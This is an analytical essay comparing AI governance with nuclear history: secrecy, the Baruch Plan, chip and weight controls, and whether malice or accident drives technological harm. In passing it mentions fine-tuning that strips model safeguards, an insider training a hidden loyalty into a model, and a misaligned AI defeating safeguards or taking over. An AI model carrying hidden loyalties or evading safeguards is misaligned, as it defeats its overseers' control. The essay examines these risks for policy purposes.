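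Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then added works from their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. Her selection therefore favors writers who found the comparison useful. It leaves out any who concluded that nuclear history has no lessons for AI and recommended nothing, although she does discuss such critics.

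She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control
- security and strategy among rival states
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The strategic works include a model that combines features of arms races and patent races. In this model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Works on domestic regulation tend to compare AI with nuclear power stations rather than bombs. One recommends "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset limits. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building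 international frameworks. The comparison with power stations is limited because engineers can estimate how likely a reactor core is to melt, but nobody has a comparably good method for estimating the risks of a large AI model.

The reviewed works mostly agree that AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, are dual-use and strategically important, and could do harm on a global scale. The familiar differences are that AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. There is also no consensus about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima. Most of the scholars decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

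### What a loose analogy can do

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, failed nuclear policies provide warnings, and the radical proposals of the 1940s make equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

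This is right, but a borrowed concept can bring assumptions with it. Hatz's example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the older doctrine, neither superpower would attack because the other would destroy it in return. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the new version as one in which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can recognize, but the sabotage has to happen before the dangerous system is finished, so somebody must decide when a rival's project has gone too far. The familiar name makes the proposal easy to understand, but also makes it sound better tested than it is.

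In 1946, governments seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. This shows that governments can consider radical proposals, but not that this one would have worked.

### Two lessons from secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split, and spent much of the next decade trying to keep such ideas from Germany. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that his secret 1934 patent achieved little, but that he later persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results and encouraged further secrecy. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases.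 Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. His efforts may not have mattered much, because the German program fell far behind for other reasons.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) shows how brief the chance for secrecy was. When news of fission broke in January 1939, Szilard wanted to warn Joliot-Curie and Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each independently thought of the possibility of a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published its neutron count on April 22. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

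Secrecy could also reveal information. In 1940 Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a technical problem that the censors had meant to leave out, and they cut it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

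Ord is more sceptical about secrecy than Grace, mainly because of the Soviet spies. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British bomb study in September 1941, at about the time American scientists received it or perhaps slightly earlier. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Ord reckons that key ideas leaked from the British and American programs roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He therefore rejects the plan to build more powerful AI first and work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. Even with security as good as at Los Alamos, he argues, rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

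The two conclusions are compatible because Grace mostly studied whether scientists could keep results out of print, while Ord mostly studied whether a government could protect detailed designs from a determined spy service. Withholding results may delay a rival who has not yet realized what to look for, but it is much less useful once the rival has.

Ord's lesson for AI, though, assumes that a leak lets a rival catch up quickly, which did not happen with the bomb. The Soviet Union had its first detailed accounts of the American plutonium bomb by 1945 but did not test one until 1949, because building the factories and obtaining the uranium took years. By Ord's own figures, scientific work was only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. A leak therefore closes the gap quickly only if the rival already has the equivalent of the factories. Several AI companies do, in the form of data centers,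 so Ord's inference is stronger for AI than for the bomb, and his advice to work on AI safety early is probably sound.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson released *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which a board including Oppenheimer had drafted. The report proposed that an international agency control the dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and making bomb material, and leave nations as much freedom as possible in everything else. It rejected the simplest option, an agreement to outlaw atomic weapons policed by inspectors, as offering "little hope" of security. Violations would be easier to spot under the agency because no nation would be allowed to have an enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what one was for.

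Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June as the American proposal. He added a condition that no country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for violations. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and the negotiations produced no agreement.

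According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied these negotiations for lessons about AI, found that early support declined because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political maneuvering in Washington. The abstract of their study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), describes support for radical control as potentially broad but also "tenuous and cynical". Governments may endorse a plan because they expect the other side to reject it.

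Secrecy also did damage inside the American government. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, Truman and other top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the growing American stockpile. They considered few ways of achieving arms control, and not knowing how many bombs the country had would have made it harder for them to negotiate limits.

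Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, give a simpler explanation, which is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most states agreed not to acquire the bomb. They argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and found that both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

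The disagreement matters for anyone drafting an AI treaty. If the Baruch Plan failed because its terms were unfair, better terms might have saved it, but they would not have helped if Stalin was determined to have a bomb and would not open his country to inspectors. The second explanation seems more likely to me on this evidence, though one failed negotiation cannot settle the question, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from a single case.

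The fairness problem applies to AI whichever explanation is right. An agreement to stop training larger models would preserve whatever lead American companies had when it took effect, and Chinese negotiators could object to it much as Soviet diplomats objected to the Baruch Plan.

### An International Atomic Energy Agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much more modest than the body Acheson's committee wanted. States keep their own reactors and enrichment plants and declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, OpenAI's leaders and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each proposed an equivalent for AI. Judging whether it could work requires finding an AI counterpart for each thing the agency deals with.

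| Nuclear control | Counterpart in AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Advanced chips | Fairly well, since both are physical and scarce |
| Enrichment | Training a model | Partly, since no visible line separates peaceful from harmful training |
| Inspection | Monitoring of computing power | Partly, since chips are harder to detect and software is harder to judge |
| The finished weapon | Trained model weights | Badly, since anyone who has the weights can copy them |

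Chips are the most promising part of the comparison. Few countries can make the most advanced ones, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that this concentration gives governments a means of controlling hardware that they lack for data or algorithms. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

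Training an AI model is like enriching uranium in that both are expensive industrial steps. According to Ord, separating the rare form of uranium took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. But enrichment has a threshold that inspectors can check. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so a plant that enriches to that level reveals that it is meant for weapons. Training has no such threshold. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and an inspector who watched the whole training run might see nothing to distinguish the two uses.

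Inspection is harder for the same reason. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check the measurements against an objective standard. No comparable test shows what an AI model will do, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between rival governments.

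Negotiators have reached agreements without perfect inspection before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many on-site inspections each would accept per year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and let underground testing continue. An AI agreement might likewise cover the largest data centers and leave smaller ones alone. Baker, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also recommends starting the technical work before an agreement looks likely. It warns against planning for the worst case, because a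 system that had to catch every conceivable violation would probably never satisfy anyone.

The comparison between chips and bomb-grade uranium no longer holds once training is over. The uranium is the product of enrichment, while chips are an input to training, so the uranium's counterpart is the file of trained weights. Because uranium is matter, nuclear inspectors can tell that some is missing by comparing the amount a plant took in with the amount it can account for. When someone copies a file, nothing goes missing, and the copy works as well as the original. A company that publishes its weights makes the model available to everyone without losing it, unlike a country that gives away a bomb.

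Sastry and colleagues recognize that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, in a line Gibbons quotes, also objects to the analogy because nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

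Controlling chips would still help somewhat, because training a more capable model takes a large number of them, and so does running thousands of copies. But the agency would have to act before training, or at least before release, whereas the IAEA can monitor a stock of uranium for decades.

The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five nuclear powers keep theirs. A similar arrangement for AI would suit someone who fears that dangerous systems will spread to terrorists or small states, but it is a poor model for addressing misalignment in the most advanced systems, because inspectors would mostly leave alone the countries that have them.

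### The critics' case

Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities, mainly because AI is so spread out. They count 51 notable machine learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. They would rather restrain what states do with AI than try to contain the technology. Their precedents include the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on dangerous maneuvers at sea, and the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. They suggest a similar pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations, along with mandatory risk assessments for companies.

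Rules of conduct survive changes in the technology, but a pledge between presidents restrains only the people who answer to them. It would do little about a lone attacker with a downloaded model, and nothing directly about a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Klyman and Piliero also rely on nuclear precedent more than their conclusion suggests. They want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans did when they told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead.

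Gibbons argues that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She finds the analogy helpful for command and control, where she likens the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. People who worry about one executive deciding to release a powerful model could similarly ask that a second person have to approve the release.

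The comparison is weaker on safety. A coded lock makes a warhead safer because the main worry is that an unauthorized person will set it off. An AI model can do harm while an authorized person is using it for an ordinary purpose, which a lock can't prevent.

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The phrase suggests a secret government program with a known enemy and a definite finish. An opinion piece in Common Dreams objects that outpacing rivals does not bring safety, and notes that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas a crash program is designed to take as little time as possible.

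Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, know most of these objections and use the nuclear precedent anyway. They say it involves dangers of similar size, offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and draws on ideas AI researchers already share. Shared ideas should help readers follow the argument, but they aren't evidence that it is correct. The record of agreements is a better reason, though it has been less encouraging since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

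Other comparisons would lead policymakers to ask different questions. If AI is like electricity, the main issues are who gets access, what it costs and how industries reorganize around it, and a treaty to stop its spread makes little sense. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, proposes comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. This comparison draws attention to indirect harm that builds up through connected systems. CISAC also warns that treating AI like a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

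### Whether to reason from precedents at all

With so many comparisons available, people can pick the one that suits them. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects to most of them in a 2024 essay, *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He accepts that an analogy can help to explain an idea, but he objects to using analogies as arguments, because a vivid one gives the impression that there is a credible model of how AI will behave when there isn't. Comparing AI to an invading alien species sounds alarming, and comparing it to dogs, which people bred to be friendly, sounds reassuring, but neither comparison helps much in understanding the systems that companies are training, which researchers can study directly.

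The objection is strong against predictions about how AI systems will behave, including whether they will act as agents with aims of their own. It is weaker against most of the nuclear lessons, which are about governments, companies and scientists. Many of the states that would negotiate over AI also negotiated over the bomb, and their reluctance to admit inspectors or accept a permanent disadvantage does not depend on the technology.

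Reasoning about AI without precedents is not obviously safer than relying on them. In May 1939 the physicist Francis Perrin reasoned directly from the physics and estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a casing to reflect neutrons back. Less than a year later Frisch and Peierls considered a purer form of uranium and faster neutrons, and their estimate was in pounds rather than tons. Perrin was a good physicist, and his question was narrower than what AI will do to the world. Ord recommends treating the history of the bomb as another traveler's account of a journey "in a nearby land", which may warn of dangers but cannot serve as a map.

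## The view that people using technology to harm are the main threat

Nuclear history is largely about what people did with a technology, and some writers think AI will follow the same pattern. In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that, judging by the history of technology so far, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to gain power and wealth. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely than a rogue AI to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and would do it much sooner.

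The essay's claim covers people who use AI "negligently, recklessly, or maliciously", and the first two words describe accidents, since a careless operator does not want the harm. A company that foresees harm and carries on for profit accepts the harm without intending it. Someone who believed that carelessness and commercial pressure cause most of the harm could therefore agree with nearly everything in the essay. The broad claim may also be true of every technology, because people control all of them and an investigator can trace almost any disaster to somebody. The narrower claim, that most of the worst harm is intended, is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. The essay offers no historical cases for either version.

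Much of the essay is about politics. The executives who signed the statement are among the people best placed to gain power from AI, and Lazar and colleagues argue that the rules these executives propose against future rogue systems would entrench that power. They compare the executives to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They also argue that most signatories must think runaway AI is some way off, because otherwise they should be shutting down their data centers, and that more immediate dangers should therefore come first. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By January 2026 Amodei was writing that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, yet his company was still running its data centers.

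### Why malice might do more harm than accident

There is a good argument for the narrower claim. Passenger aircraft designers work to make failures rarer and less deadly, while weapons designers use the same kind of skill to make their products deadlier, often with a government's money and a rival to beat. The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the bomb tested at Trinity seven years earlier.

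Intelligent attackers also look for weaknesses, whereas accidents expose them only by chance. Suppose a chemical plant has three independent safety valves, each of which fails one day in a thousand. All three will fail together by chance about once in a billion days, but a saboteur who knows the plant can disable them all in one night. Safety engineering depends heavily on failures being independent, and a person who means harm can make them coincide.

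The next step in the argument is that governments organized the largest deliberate killings of the twentieth century. They could do so because they had armies, police forces, tax revenue and lists of where people lived, none of which a lone murderer has. It therefore seems reasonable to worry about what states would do with better tools. This step is weaker than it looks, though, because states have also run many of the most dangerous technologies and have a long record of accidents and tolerated side effects. Comparing that record with their deliberate harm requires the sort of count that later sections attempt.

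The last step in the argument is that misuse should arrive before rogue AI because it requires less capable systems. A person who wants to do harm with AI already has a motive and money and can act in the physical world, so the AI only has to supply the missing skill. A rogue AI would need aims of its own and enough ability to pursue them while people tried to stop it. This is plausible, but the risk that arrives first isn't necessarily the worse one, and the interval may be short. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei expects biological risks soon and thinks serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind". If he is right, a government that dealt with the risks strictly in order of arrival would have little time to deal with autonomous AI.

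### Whose intention counted at Hiroshima

The atomic bomb is the main example for this view. The American government paid for a device whose only use was destruction, chose cities as targets and destroyed two of them. No nuclear accident has killed nearly as many people at once.

The usual reply is that many of the bomb's builders did not want this. Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat, as described earlier, wanted a deterrent against Germany, and the scientists did not choose how the government used the bomb. Einstein's position was similar. *The Invisible Future*, a response to Bill Joy's essay, counts him among the earliest doubters of nuclear technology because his 1939 letter to Roosevelt called for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". But Einstein was worried about who would get the weapon, and the action he asked for helped create it.

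*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes a meeting shortly after Germany's surrender at which some physicists felt work on the atomic bomb should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because, he said, the United Nations was about to be founded and ought to know in advance that atomic weapons existed. Joy finds this reason a bit strange and suspects momentum mattered more, since the Trinity test was close. He also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the United States dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

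The reply is right about the builders, but Hiroshima was still a deliberate harm, because what counts is the aim of the government that used the bomb. An interviewer who had questioned every physicist at Los Alamos in 1943 might have found hardly anyone who wanted to burn a Japanese city, and would have had no warning of what happened. The good intentions of AI developers may be an equally poor guide to what later owners or governments will do with their systems. The example of the bomb therefore supports Lazar and colleagues rather well on this point.

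The officials who ordered the atomic bombing wanted to end a war and treated mass death as a means to that end, so the Oppenheimer case does not support the idea that the people to fear are fanatics. If Dyson is right, they also acted partly because a large project was already moving and stopping it would have taken an unusual person. An act can be deliberate and still result in large part from pressures that nobody designed, so the bombing does not clearly support either side.

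### Accident and abuse in the nanotechnology dispute

A generation ago, people had much the same argument about malice and accident over molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with machines about the size of molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in the 1980s. Some early proposals involved machines that could copy themselves, and Drexler warned that tough replicators might outcompete bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. This outcome became known as grey goo.

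Joy was then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, a computer company. He argued that the weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities, so few besides states could build them. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these. Knowledge alone would be enough, so he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication would make it much worse, because one machine could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, had killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

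Joy was at least as worried about mistakes as about malicious individuals, though later writers have mostly taken up the second fear. He thought an engineered plague could come from an army, a terrorist or an accident, and that grey goo could begin with a simple laboratory error. His example of the largest unintended consequence of technology so far was the overuse of antibiotics, which had bred resistant bacteria even though each prescription may have seemed sensible when the doctor wrote it. He preferred to give up certain lines of research altogether, which makes more sense for someone who fears both carelessness and malice than for someone who only wants to keep tools away from criminals.

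In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed sudden ways that humanity might go extinct, and ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm estimate. He ranked the accident lower because responsible engineers have many ways to prevent it. They can avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. These precautions do not hinder someone who builds a destructive version on purpose. Bostrom also thought it would be hard to defend against such a person, because a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide system to stop it.

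He then qualified the distinction by noting that even if nanotechnology could be made safe in principle, states might build weapons with it, and an arms race could leave them with arsenals that might go off by accident. Such a race would be dangerous because each side would gain by building up faster than the other and, in a crisis, by striking first. Bostrom compared this with nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert, which states build deliberately but which could start a war by accident. A state may even make its own forces somewhat risky on purpose, so that its threats leave something to chance. Classifying such a war as deliberate or accidental requires deciding whether the decision to build the weapons counts, or only the decision to fire them.

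Drexler also came to think that people were paying too much attention to accidents. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines, because systems that could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition. This shifted the worry from laboratory accidents to what states might do on purpose. But states can compete without malice, since both sides in an arms race may believe they are defending themselves.

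Nobody has built the machines they were arguing about, so events have not shown who was right. The reasoning is still useful, because it shows that ranking malice above accident depended on designers being able to choose a safe design and know they had done so. AI developers are less able to do this. Amodei describes AI models as "grown rather than built", and his company has to run experiments to find out what its products will do. No developer can yet leave misalignment out of a model the way an engineer can leave self-replication out of a machine. Even in 2002, Bostrom ranked at least one mistake above an act of malice, placing a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a doomsday virus released by a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic fifth.

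### Lone attackers with expert help

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by the AI developer Amodei, is the most detailed recent version of the misuse argument. It has separate sections on people who use AI to destroy and people who use it to seize power. Amodei takes the first problem largely from Joy. Killing on a huge scale requires both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two seldom go together. A person who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined character, and therefore a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill strangers is more likely to lack the skill and patience.

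There have been exceptions, such as Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei also mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed, even though one member had trained in virology. Amodei fears that AI will remove this barrier by guiding an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months. In mid-2025, his company's measurements suggested that language models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

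On the historical record alone, lone attackers are a minor danger, since they have killed few people compared with governments. Amodei argues that this gives little reassurance, because a barrier has held them back and AI is removing it. That may well be right, but the conclusion then depends on what AI models can do and on how many people want to commit mass murder. The history of technology provides a few illustrations but little of the evidence.

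The number of willing attackers is the hardest part to estimate. Amodei thinks the best objection to his view, which he says he has rarely heard anyone raise, is that people may not use a weapon merely because they can. A plague might infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and does not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. He notes that styles of murder seem to follow fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

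Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* puts the objection more bluntly, arguing that few people seriously attempt mass killing and that those who do are rather bad at it. Otherwise, the world would already look very different, even without AI. But he thinks the damage from such attacks follows a power law, meaning a few events account for most of the total. A long run of failures is therefore poor evidence of safety, because the first success could be worse than everything before it. This reasoning seems right, and it limits what historical averages can show.

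Defenses against ordinary criminals are also weaker than one might expect. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening such orders would help whether the attacker had learned the technique from an AI model or a textbook. His company runs a program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. For some models, the program accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running them. Competitors can save that money by not running such a program, so competition may cause this defense to fail even though the companies have no wish to help malicious users.

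### Seizing power with AI

Amodei considers the seizure of power a bigger worry than destruction, probably by a substantial margin. The two threats come from different people. When attack is much easier than defense, even weak actors can cause destruction, so the danger depends on how many people might attack. Seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, so that threat comes mainly from the strongest actors and those closest to AI.

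The historical part of this argument is that rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in the streets of Moscow, but their forces never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do much of the work that now requires soldiers, police and officials. Amodei imagines swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that could pick out dissent from billions of conversations, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice better than any human minister could give. Soldiers might hold their fire because they have family in the crowd or because the people in front of them talk them out of shooting, but a drone would refuse only if someone had built it to.

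The argument from history is most persuasive here because it identifies a cause as well as a pattern. As the first section described, Mary Hesse held that the shared features in a good analogy must be causally connected to the conclusion. Dependence on willing helpers has limited what tyrants could do, and AI could plausibly reduce that dependence. Researchers can investigate both claims, and neither depends on AI resembling a bomb.

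Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He supports giving democracies AI tools for defense but warns that their governments could use the tools against their own citizens. American safeguards include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the army for domestic policing. He fears a government could get around such rules and the norms behind them because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

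The order of Amodei's list is open to dispute. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, whereas the threat to others should be judged by how aggressive a state is abroad. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of AI-enabled repression in China, which lends some support to the objection. Mowshowitz thinks the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Amodei's ranking of AI companies fourth also deserves some suspicion, since he runs one. He admits that this is awkward and that companies control the data centers, the models and the expertise. He points out that they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, which is a fair reason to rank them below governments, but they still warrant concern. An employee with enough access might train a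 hidden loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would remain if a government later bought the model.

A coup of this kind also requires that somebody can control the AI. In Mowshowitz's summary of the point in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, if an AI system could take over, a person who controls it could too. A dictator whose drones had their own aims would soon lose power. How much to worry about misuse of the most powerful systems therefore depends partly on how well alignment goes. If alignment proves easy, the main problem will be choosing who gives the orders, but if it proves very hard, keeping the systems away from bad people will not be enough.

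### Mass killing with simple tools

Much of the worst deliberate killing needed little advanced technology. In Rwanda in 1994, organizers and their followers murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, many with machetes and clubs. The Khmer Rouge killed a large share of Cambodia's population through execution, forced labor and hunger while dismantling much of the country's modern economy. Governments have also caused enormous famines by sending armed men with carts to seize grain.

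Such cases make it very plausible that people are dangerous, and that organized hatred or indifference can kill on a scale few industrial accidents approach. But they weaken the view's claim about technology. If machetes were enough, the history of deliberate killing is mostly political history, and it gives less guidance about which new technologies to fear. Counting all the victims of the century's regimes as evidence about technology would include many deaths that better control of technology could not have prevented.

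Technology does seem to change how many people have to take part in a mass killing. The killing in Rwanda needed very many people willing to attack neighbors at close range. The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima carried a crew of twelve, although an enormous workforce had made the bomb, mostly without knowing what it was. Amodei's drones would need even fewer people at the moment of killing. The low-technology cases therefore don't much weaken his argument about coups, and arguably support it, because they show how many willing people a massacre used to require. They are a bigger problem for a general claim that advanced technology has done most of its harm through malice.

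### From tools to systems that act

The record has a more basic limitation as a guide to AI. Every technology in it was a tool without aims, so the only intentions involved were human. We can therefore learn very little from it about machines that can make plans. A later section discusses whether AI systems are enough like agents for this to matter, but the possibility already affects the argument that malice is worse than accident. That argument relied on the fact that a malicious person searches for weaknesses and makes safeguards fail together. A capable AI system pursuing an end its developers did not intend might do the same, and the contrast between malice and accident would then largely disappear.

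One answer is that people will keep the most dangerous decisions for themselves. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no leader, elected or not, would let a machine make the most important decision of their life. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to the article, this was easy to agree on because neither would have considered giving AI that authority anyway. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

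The title fits the view that people are the main threat, but the dangers the commentary describes do not come from malice. AI could make war more likely through an arms race in which each side feels less secure, through deception and misjudgment, and through weapons that leave less time to think. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide how to respond, and maneuvering hypersonic missiles could cut that to less than ten minutes. A frightened president who launched after a false alarm would have made a human decision, but would not really be a "rogue human".

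Nuclear launch is also an unusually easy case for keeping humans in control, because leaders have strong reasons to guard it. Companies and ministries have good reasons to hand over ordinary decisions, such as whom to hire or how to route electricity, whenever a machine makes them better or more cheaply. Joy took his account of where this might lead from Kaczynski, which made him uncomfortable. In the passage he quotes, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated for anyone to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski suggested that people might easily drift into this dependence without voluntarily handing over power or the machines willfully seizing it.

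## The view that accidents and incentives do more damage than malice

Nobody in Kaczynski's story of growing dependence on machines means any harm. Two broader views of dangerous technology also don't involve malice. One blames accidents, which happen because some systems are too complicated for anyone to run safely. The other blames incentives, which lead capable and decent people to take risks they would rather avoid. Many people hold both views, since both imply that most of the danger would remain even if malicious people were caught. But the remedies differ, because a company that fears losing to a rival may skip the safety engineering that would prevent its accidents.

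### Why Perrow called some accidents normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the accident view in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought that in some systems the real cause of a disaster is the way failures combine, since parts will always break and people will always make mistakes. Investigators usually look for the broken part or the operator's mistake, which he thought misses this cause.

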